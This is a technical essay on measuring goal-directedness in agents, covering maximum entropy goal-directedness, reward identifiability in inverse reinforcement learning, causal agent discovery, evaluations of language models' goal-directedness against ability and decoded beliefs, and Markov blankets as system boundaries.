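The class matters even more for imperfect agents. When MacDermott and colleagues made an agent take a random action 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the class. This is probably because MEG is based on a model in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent errs just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The network can fit a utility function under which those errors are less serious. Both scores fell as the agent became more random, and both were below 0.1 when 90% of its actions were random.

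### Goals that produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Its basic theorem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved in 2000, gives the exact set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh use, a reward function R fits policy π if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^−1 R ≥ 0

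Here R lists the reward for each state, P_a and P_π give the probabilities of moving between states under action a and under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The inverse matrix sums the discounted future rewards, so the condition means that the observed action is worth at least as much as any alternative in every state. Many reward functions satisfy it, and R = 0 always does.

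*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. For example, suppose a mouse walks from cell A through cell B to cell C, where it gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese and the trip ends. Let γ be 0.9, and give B a potential of 10 and the other cells 0. The reward for stepping into B is now 9, and the reward for stepping from B to the cheese is 1 − 10 = −9. The whole trip is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the same as before, even though the single-step rewards suggest that the mouse wants to reach B and avoid the cheese. Going back and forth between A and B gains nothing,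 because the reward for stepping back to A is −10, which discounts to −9 and cancels the 9 for entering B.

Another change redistributes reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If pressing a lever produces cheese half the time, a mouse that values cheese at 1 and no cheese at 0 expects 0.5 from each press. A mouse that values cheese at −9 and no cheese at 10 also expects 0.5. The two mice will press equally often, even though they have opposite preferences about cheese.

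Neither shaping nor redistribution affects MEG. Shaping shifts every policy's average utility by the same constant, and redistribution doesn't change it, so the most random policy at each level of competence stays the same. These ambiguities therefore affect which goal we attribute to the system, but not how goal-directed we say it is.

Optimal behaviour is consistent with a wider range of goals than this. According to Skalse and colleagues, it fits any reward function under which the same actions are best. Noisy behaviour can be more informative, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much they matter. If we know how noisy the 80% mouse's choices are, we can infer from its 4-to-1 odds how strongly it prefers cheese, whereas the flawless mouse's choices show only that it prefers cheese. The wider range of goals that fit optimal behaviour does affect MEG. In CliffWorld, the same route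 is optimal for a wide goal region and for a narrow one, but the two goals give very different scores.

Recent results mostly extend these limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers much more general sets of states and actions, and finds that noisy behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes in states the system never reaches. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers players who respond to one another. Observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover a player's exact reward, so the paper aims for a reward that produces approximately the same responses.

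More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states the reason as a theorem. If two possible worlds produce identical records but have different right answers, any procedure that uses only the records gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

### Goals and ways of pursuing them

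All these results assume that we know how the system turns a goal into action, whether perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward function, and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. The flawless mouse fits at least these pairs:

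| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best move | Cheese is good |
| Chooses the worst move | Cheese is bad |
| Goes to the cheese whatever the reward is | Nothing matters |
| Chooses the move with the highest immediate reward | Each move the mouse actually makes pays 1 |
| Chooses the move with the lowest immediate reward | Each move the mouse actually makes costs 1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the bottom three degenerate pairs. In one, the planner ignores its reward, which makes it a device in the sense of the agent-or-device test. In another, the reward is for making the moves one actually makes, which is the trivial goal described earlier. Their argument has five steps.

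1. Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't restrict the goal at all.
2. The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the shortest description.
3. The degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any pair can be. A program for any fitting pair also yields the policy, by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair.
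4. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the first two rows, adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.
5. The pair that a sensible person would choose is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. For humans, it has to specify which parts of behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to get such details right.

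If all five hold, a simplicity prior favours a degenerate pair over the sensible one. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the argument already assumes we know what the agent would do in every situation. Counting computing time doesn't help either, because a planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

The fifth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from biases. This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but for the step to hold, the pair must also be more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may combine roughly the right goals with roughly the right biases. The degenerate pairs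 would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, since they would need that program plus a few extra lines. Even 50 extra bits would reduce a pair's weight by a factor of about 10^15, so a slightly longer pair can be far less probable.

The argument might also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could construct a degenerate explanation in which the initial state is empty and the laws list everything that happens. Most people don't conclude from this that Occam's razor fails in physics. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any split between laws and initial conditions that gives the right predictions, while someone who wants to know a person's goals needs the right split.

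Neither reply addresses the fourth step. A program that picks the largest number is about as long as one that picks the smallest, and "cheese is good" is about as long as "cheese is bad". So I think the argument shows that we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite, but it doesn't show that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs.

Measures of agency avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. MEG assumes that an agent is as random as its level of success allows, and Orseau and colleagues assume that it takes a best action except for occasional errors. Armstrong and Mindermann would call these normative assumptions, because they define what counts as rational and can't be learned from observation. If they are wrong, the result can be wrong too. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but always turns right out of habit. It scores 0 for getting cheese and 0.69 for reaching the right-hand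 cell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the same danger for reward inference. When the assumed decision model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's.

### Narrowing the class

The simplest protection against trivial goals is to stop the utility function from depending on actions, as MacDermott and colleagues do. If utility depends only on whether the mouse eats, the mouse that always turns left scores 0 again. This restriction can also help identify the right goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reports that a reward that depends on both state and action can only be determined up to shaping, however much data there is. A reward that depends on the state alone can be determined up to a constant, provided that any shaping other than by a constant would make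 it depend on the action again.

Excluding actions from the utility function doesn't help if the state records them. For example, if turning left always leads to the left cell, a goal about cells is also a goal about turns. Whether the exclusion helps therefore depends on which other variables the utility function may use.

MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, and Kosoy's formula includes such a penalty. Suppose a mouse makes 100 left-or-right moves. Predicting all of them saves 100 bits compared with random guessing. If the moves follow no pattern, a utility function that rewards exactly those moves also takes about 100 bits to write down, so the net gain is zero. If the mouse is following cheese and that goal takes 20 bits, the net gain is 80. The penalty therefore prevents a measure from fitting a goal to noise. But a mouse that always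 turns left can also be described by a short goal, so its habit still looks like a goal unless the measure also considers an equally short description that involves no goal.

New environments can separate goals that fit an agent's behavior equally well in the old one. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It might care only about x, or it might also like square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. To find out, an observer can move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, y must be worth something to it.

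Amin and Singh also show how few experiments would be enough if the experimenter could control every transition between states:

- To find the agent's favourite state, offer it choices between pairs of states and keep the winners. One experiment can test many pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. The same method finds the least favourite state.
- For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. The odds give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

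With 1,000 states, finding the best and worst states takes about 10 experiments each, and measuring the rewards of all the others to within 0.01 takes about 7 more. Unless the reward is constant, this determines it up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had a largest error on any square that averaged more than 5. They found that choosing further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible identified the reward effectively. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, with the aim of generalising to new tasks.

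These successes don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. If the agent might not be optimal, its behavior in a new maze could reveal a new bias just as easily as a new preference.

Testing in several environments also matters for anyone who wants to use an inferred goal in a new environment. Suppose the lever now produces cheese 90% of the time. The mouse that likes cheese expects a reward of 0.9 from a press, and the mouse that prefers to go without expects −9 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = −7.1, so they no longer behave alike. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward can depend on the result of an action, data from one environment can leave its average value completely undetermined wherever the transition probabilities change. But the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement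 Learning* (2026) reports a proof that data from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that a reward transfers, even if the data don't identify it completely.

Another option is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand against Bob, who bets confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two goals are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, its code could show whether the decision depends on an estimate from the cards or on one from Bob's behaviour. But this only works if the variables in the code represent what their names suggest.

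## The variables in the model

A utility function can only express preferences about the variables it is allowed to depend on. Leaving out one variable can lower the flawless mouse's score from the maximum to zero.

As before, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse always goes to it. If utility depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese, MEG is log 2 = 0.69. Suppose instead that utility may depend only on which cell the mouse ends up in. The possible goals are then to be on the left, to be on the right, or neither. None of these changes when the cheese moves, so every policy in MEG's family goes left with the same probability q wherever the cheese is. The mouse goes left half the time, so the average log-probability of its moves is

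½ log q + ½ log(1 − q)

This is highest at q = ½, where it equals −0.69. Uniform guessing does equally well, so the score is 0. In this model, the mouse still sees the cheese and its moves depend on the cheese, but no fixed preference for a cell predicts those moves.

If utility is allowed to depend on both the cell and the cheese's position, it can be 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise, and the score returns to 0.69. Recording the cell as "the one with the cheese" or "the other one" has the same effect, even though the recorded cell is still one variable with two values.

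Omitting a variable can also lead a modeller to infer the wrong goal. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, the flawless mouse goes right 90% of the time. The best prediction from cells alone is now that the mouse goes right with probability 0.9, which scores 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 + log 2 = 0.37. A modeller who considered only goals about cells would conclude that the mouse has a moderate desire to be on the right.

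### Reading the score as evidence

MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. A system can get the maximum score for its own actions (see the previous section), and a misleadingly low score if it pursues something nobody thought to measure. They therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. On this reading, the score of zero for cells is correct, because the cell where the mouse ends up provides no evidence that the mouse is pursuing anything.

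Including a variable can change a system's score even if the system has no influence over that variable. Suppose a robot hears "apple" or "pear" with equal probability and always brings the right fruit. By the same calculation as for the mouse, it scores 0 if utility depends only on the fruit delivered, and 0.69 if utility can also depend on the instruction. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about any system that takes its goal as an input.

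They also note that the score can depend on how finely a variable divides outcomes. Suppose a mouse can see three cells containing no cheese, one piece and two pieces, and always goes to the two pieces. If the variable is the number of pieces the mouse gets, the score is log 3 = 1.10. If the variable is only whether the mouse gets any cheese, the best prediction is an even split between the two cells with cheese, and the score drops to log ½ − log ⅓ = 0.41.

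### Means that look like ends

A mouse may want cheese only because it relieves hunger. Getting the cheese is then a mediator, a variable that lies between the mouse's move and what it ultimately wants. The mediator screens the move off from hunger if, once we know whether the mouse got the cheese, its move tells us nothing more about whether it will be hungry. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases

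MEG(target) ≤ MEG(mediator)

where each score is the highest that any utility function over that variable can produce. They call the mediator a pseudo-terminal goal, because it looks like something the system wants for its own sake.

The proof turns any utility function over the target into an equivalent one over the mediator. Suppose relief from hunger is worth 1 and follows 90% of the time if the mouse gets cheese and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The equivalent function over the mediator then assigns 0.9 to getting cheese and 0.2 to missing it. Every policy has the same average utility under both functions, so both produce the same family of policies and the same score. The mediator's score therefore can't be lower than the target's.

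The agency score for the same behavior can be higher with one variable than with another. If one piece of cheese is enough to relieve hunger, a mouse that always takes two pieces scores 0.41 when the variable is hunger relief and 1.10 when it is the number of pieces.

The theorem doesn't apply to the model that records only cells, because the cell doesn't screen the move off from getting the cheese. A mouse in the left cell has cheese if its policy is to follow the cheese, and has none if its policy is to avoid it. The cheese's position affects both the move and the result, so the mediator has to include it.

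Evidence of a distant goal should already be visible in nearer variables. MacDermott and colleagues say that an agent that is goal-directed toward next week must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow. The drawback is that picking the variable with the highest score favours means over ends.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments to separate means from ends. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

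The main example is a mouse on ice that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.

1. Pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism, which describes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanisms here are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right.
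2. Look for arrows between the mechanisms by changing one while holding the others fixed. Choosing right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, this falls to 0.30, and a mouse that learns of the change will choose left. An arrow therefore runs from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's. Another runs from the ice, because a mouse that slips 75% of the time should also choose left.
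3. Test whether the mouse cares about a variable for its own sake, by cutting off everything downstream of that variable. If getting the cheese no longer depends on position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, so there is nothing to cut and the mouse goes on adapting to the cheese's location.
4. Test whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice will bring about, by cutting off everything downstream of the choice. If the choice no longer affects position, the mouse has no reason to adapt.
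5. An arrow that passes both tests is a terminal arrow. The variable whose mechanism adapts is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it adapts to is a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse must be able to learn about these changes, for example over many trials. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can make any variable follow any fixed rule. These conditions are hard to meet with a real animal. One of the assumptions also rules out agents that share a utility. When a human and a robot assistant have the same goal, the method treats them as a single agent.

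MacDermott and colleagues object that the method doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanisms. The method finds an agent only in the version with them, whereas MEG gives both versions the same score.

### What happens when a variable is left out

Kenton and colleagues say that the labels depend on which variables are in the model. If the model omits a utility but includes its direct causes, the method labels those causes as utilities. If it omits a decision but includes the variables that the decision directly affects, the method labels those as decisions.

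The mouse on ice example shows both effects. If the model omits the cheese variable, position affects no other variable, but the mouse still reverses its choice when the ice changes. The result is that the mouse appears to want to be on the right. If the model omits the choice variable instead, the mouse's usual position changes when the cheese's usual location does, so the method labels position a decision.

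In Kenton and colleagues' smallest example, a designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines what thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether its readings are correct. Three modellers each include different variables.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
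| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is neither a decision nor a utility in the first model, a decision in the second, and a utility in the third. The models don't contradict one another, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between them. In a model that includes the blueprint, the mechanism is how builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer. In a model without the blueprint, the mechanism is which thermometer gets built, which would change if people measured temperature on another scale.

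Omitting variables can even make an agent detectable. Kenton and colleagues describe an algorithm that repeatedly picks an arm of a slot machine and receives a reward. In a model of two rounds, the first round's reward affects the second round's policy, which requires an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. Their method doesn't allow such arrows, so they remove the first round's choice and reward, then merge each mechanism with its counterpart in the other round. The algorithm's response to a past reward now appears as a direct response to the machine's payout odds, and the method correctly labels the choice of arm a decision and the reward a utility.

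In an Alignment Forum post about agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be free to walk around his garden.

### One agent or two

The number of agents can also depend on the variables in the model. Actor-critic systems are a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. One part, the critic, estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the other, the actor, uses those estimates to choose an action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward.

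Kenton and colleagues give the actor and the critic different utilities. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate of the reward for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(reward − estimate)², which is highest when the estimate is accurate. In the full model, their method finds two agents.

Suppose action A brings a reward of 1 and action B a reward of 3. An accurate critic estimates 1 and 3, and the actor chooses B. If we swap the rewards but hold the critic's rule fixed, its estimates stay at 1 and 3, and the actor still chooses B. The actor adapts to the critic but not directly to the world. If the critic is free to adapt, it learns the new rewards and the actor switches to A.

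A smaller model leaves out the estimates and both parts' utilities, keeping only the action, the state and the reward. In this model, changing the rewards changes the choice of action, and the critic no longer appears as a separate step. There is one agent, which chooses actions to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate descriptions at different levels of detail.

They reject a third model, which treats the critic as an agent but the actor as part of the environment. In that model, the state and the reward don't lie on the path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so a standard analysis of incentives would wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence either, even though it picks actions for the reward they bring. Applying the method to the same variables exposes the error, because the actor's rule adapts to the critic's estimates. So although the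 labels depend on the list of variables, experiments can show that a labelling is wrong for a given list.

A similar ambiguity affects a proposed safeguard for content recommenders. The proposal rewards the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so it gains nothing by changing those opinions. But if engineers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the predictions, and the recommender adapts to it. Kenton and colleagues point out that the usual diagram looks the same whether or not the user model is built from past clicks. The difference appears only when the diagram includes the mechanisms.

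### Measuring against ability

Evaluators of language models must also choose which variables to use. They can compare a model's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, the best behaviour it is capable of, or the best behaviour given its beliefs.

Everitt and colleagues compare behaviour with ability. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10% of its height. Models could measure as often as they liked. There were four main tasks:

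- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- Work out such a division and also build it, with a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- Do the same without being told the heights.

The subtasks they used to estimate ability included building a specified pair of towers.

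In the third task, comparing the models with their own abilities instead of the best possible result changed the verdict. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their measured abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers when that was the whole task, but they did only about as well as the other models when they also had to plan, so they scored lower for goal-directedness.

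Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then continued without taking any more. Longer inputs don't fully explain the decline, because the Gemini models generally did better when researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of its estimated ability.

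The estimate of ability depends on how the evaluator divides up the task. Everitt and colleagues note that a model can look fully goal-directed under one division but not under another. They also assess goal-directedness only toward the goal given in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may take fewer measurements for the sake of brevity, and a score that leaves out brevity would count this as a lack of goal-directedness.

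### Measuring against beliefs

An agent with a false map can take a wrong turn while doing its best to reach its goal. To allow for this, Arghal and colleagues scored one agent against both the real map and a map decoded from its internal activity. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time to reach a goal square. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six densities of walls, with 10 random grids for each combination and 10 runs on each grid.

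To decode the agent's map, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict what was in each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. The decoder was correct about 70% of the time. They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map, using the most likely positions of the agent and the goal.

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real map | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Real mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
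|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were best moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures comes from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

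But on the largest grids, 61.1% of the moves that looked like mistakes on the decoded map were best moves on the real one. When the decoded map replaced the real one, about 13% of all moves on those grids went from wrong to right, and about 13% went from right to wrong. The overall scores of 78.7% and 78.5% are therefore almost identical, even though roughly a quarter of the individual verdicts changed.

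The decoded map explains the agent's moves slightly worse than the real map at every size, though it should explain them better if it were exactly what the agent acted on. Some of the excused mistakes may therefore be decoding errors that happened to fit the agent's moves. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real map. Part of that gain may be automatic, because a longer list of positions makes more moves count as best.

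They also found a pattern that would not show up in a score based only on reaching the goal. In grids containing a key that opened nothing, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in a 9-by-9 grid where it had to fetch a key and open a door. They decoded probabilities for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, rather than decoding a single map. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. Their belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action, given the decoded beliefs, minus the expected value of the action taken.

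Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a door is open. Trying the door is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is shut, and a detour is worth 0.5 either way. Trying the door has an expected value of 0.6, so an agent that takes the detour has a gap of 0.1. An agent that knew whether the door was open could expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The detour falls 0.3 short of that, of which 0.1 is the gap and 0.2 comes from not knowing whether the door is open.

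Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with moves they forced it to make immediately, over 3,194 decisions.

| Average | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The total shortfall fell by 15%, but the gap fell by 43%, so the model's behaviour improved much more when judged against its decoded beliefs than when judged by the total shortfall. The decoded beliefs became less certain, so the improvement didn't come from greater certainty about the grid.

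The inferred values are a weak point. They predicted 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so a change in the scale of the values could explain part of the fall in the gap.

Inaccurate beliefs don't explain every failure. In the 2,465 decisions where the decoder identified the state correctly both before and after reasoning, the gap was still 0.288 after reasoning. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then moved into it.

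Decoded beliefs may not belong in a causal model of the agent, because a decoder can find information that the network never uses. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing the activations in a single layer changed none of 456 moves, but replacing them in all layers at once did change the moves. Okcu and colleagues likewise found that editing activations during reasoning gave them little control over the action. When they transplanted written reasoning from another decision, the model's choice followed the transplanted text.

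## The boundary between system and surroundings

Two modellers can agree on which variables to include and still disagree about which ones belong to the system. For example, counting the mouse's nose as part of its surroundings raised the mouse's MEG score from 0.19 to 0.69. Redrawing the boundary can change what counts as the best possible behaviour, even though, unlike leaving out a variable, it discards no information.

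### Shrinking the screen

Engineers face this choice when they train programs to play video games. The game produces a high-resolution image, a preprocessing step shrinks it, and a neural network uses the small image to choose an action. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the shrinking can count as part of the environment, which then produces small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones. Many learning algorithms perform the same computation either way.

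The optimal value function, which gives the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect after each state and action, does change with the boundary. If two large screens shrink to the same small image, only a policy that receives the large screens can respond to them differently. The best policy may therefore collect more reward under the boundary where it receives the large screens.

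Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely contexts, A and B, and only one available action, which pays 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has a single candidate for the reward function, and it predicts 0.5 in both contexts. Since the learner can't tell A from B, we could equally say that there is one context, where the action pays 1 or 0 at random. A standard analysis guarantees that the learner will earn, on average, at least

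v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v* is the best possible average reward, which is 0.5. C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and it is 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error due to limited data, which we can take to be 0. ε_approx is the mean squared error of the best candidate function.

| Boundary | Expected reward | Candidate's prediction | ε_approx | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
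| A and B are different contexts | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| There is one context | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

No reward is below 0, so a guarantee of at least −0.5 adds no information. The learner earns 0.5 under both descriptions because it has no choice to make.

### Removing the boundary from the analysis

Jiang shows that for an analysis not to depend on the boundary, it is sufficient that its assumptions and its definition of the best result refer to states and actions only through the values that the candidate functions assign to them, averaged over data that arise naturally. These values are the same wherever the boundary is. In the example, the candidate now has to be right on average under every policy that the candidates would recommend, rather than in each context, and minimising squared error has to find it reliably. A prediction of 0.5 meets these requirements, and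 the guarantee is 0.5 under both boundaries.

Both restrictions in the condition are needed. If an analyst could use a function equal to 1 in context A and 0 elsewhere, they could ask about A alone, which would bring the boundary back. Using a dataset collected only in A would also bring it back.

A drawback is that the analysis no longer gives the value of any particular state. It also compares the learner with the policy derived from a valid candidate function, rather than with the best possible policy. Someone still has to choose the candidate functions, so one modelling choice has partly replaced another. Jiang describes the condition as not perfectly rigorous and doesn't propose discarding the older analyses, which are mathematically easier.

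The average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on where the boundary is drawn, since it can be measured by running the policy. The best achievable reward does depend on the boundary, and so does any score that divides by it, such as the measure of Everitt and colleagues. An extreme example is a computer game whose random events come from a pseudorandom number generator. If the generator's internal state counts as something the agent could observe, nothing in the game is random. A player who guesses half of the coin flips correctly is then doing badly, but the same player is doing as well as possible if the state counts as hidden.

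The choice of boundary can also make a goal hard to detect. Jiang describes a problem that we can picture as a game ending with two doors, one of which has a prize behind it. Earlier moves affect how likely the prize is to be behind the left door. A player who can't see the prize should use those moves to make the left door likely to have it. A player who can see the prize will win anyway, so its earlier moves can be anything. Jiang shows that demonstrations by a player who can see the prize can be completely useless to a learner who can't. An observer who wrongly assumed that the demonstrator couldn't see the prize would also find little sign of a goal in its early moves.

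### Markov blankets

Instead of choosing a boundary, one could try to find it in the system's own statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Suppose the inside and the outside both copy a variable made of two fair, independent bits. If you know both bits, you already know the inside and the outside, so observing one gives you no more information about the other. If you know only one bit, observing the inside still gives you the other bit, so you then know the whole outside.

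| Bits included in the blanket | Information that inside and outside still share |
|---|---|
| None | 2 bits |
| One | 1 bit |
| Both | 0 bits |

A modeller who records only one of the bits will therefore conclude that there is no blanket. Adding a variable can also destroy a blanket. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a burglar alarm that responds to movement and to power surges, which are independent of each other. Once you know that the alarm went off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely, so conditioning on the alarm makes movement and surges dependent.

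The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s for reasoning with networks of probabilities. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues later gave them a much larger role in the free energy principle, which holds that a persisting system with a blanket can be described as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inward, and active states, which carry it outward. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* identifies these, for a brain, as the sensory receptors and the muscles. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues argue that every living system has a Markov blanket. If so, biology might supply the boundary that a measure of agency needs.

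### What a search for blankets assumes

Whether a search finds a Markov blanket also depends on how often the system is recorded. Suppose the outside is a fresh coin flip at every step, the boundary copies the outside's previous value, and the inside copies the boundary's previous value. In a record of every step, the boundary's current value determines the inside's next value, and the outside's current value adds no information. If only every second step is recorded, the inside's next recorded value is a copy of the outside's current value, while the boundary's current value comes from an earlier flip. A full bit of information then seems to pass directly from the outside to the inside.

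Many methods also assume that probabilities stay the same over time. Suppose a furnace runs on 90% of winter days and 10% of summer days, and the neighbour's chimney smokes at the same rates, independently within each season. Separate records for winter and summer show no link between the two houses. A pooled record with equal numbers of winter and summer days shows 0.32 bits of shared information. The modeller could remove the link by adding the season to the blanket, but would first have to notice that the season matters.

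Real measurements never show exactly zero interaction, so someone also has to decide how small a link to ignore. In the following system, a boundary b pushes an inside x and an outside y with strength c:

- db/dt = −b + noise
- dx/dt = −x + cb + noise
- dy/dt = −y + cb + noise

The three noises are independent and equally strong. Neither x nor y affects the other, but they remain correlated given the current value of b, because both depend on earlier values of b, which the current value doesn't fully determine. The remaining correlation is c²/(4 + c²).

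| Strength c | Remaining correlation | Independent snapshots needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | about 41,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | about 640,000 |

In the last column, the correlation must be twice its standard error. A modeller testing 10,000 snapshots would usually conclude that the two weaker systems have a blanket and the strongest does not. With a million snapshots, the modeller would usually conclude that none of the three has one. A modeller who ignored every correlation below 0.01 would conclude that the two weaker systems have a blanket, however much data they collected.

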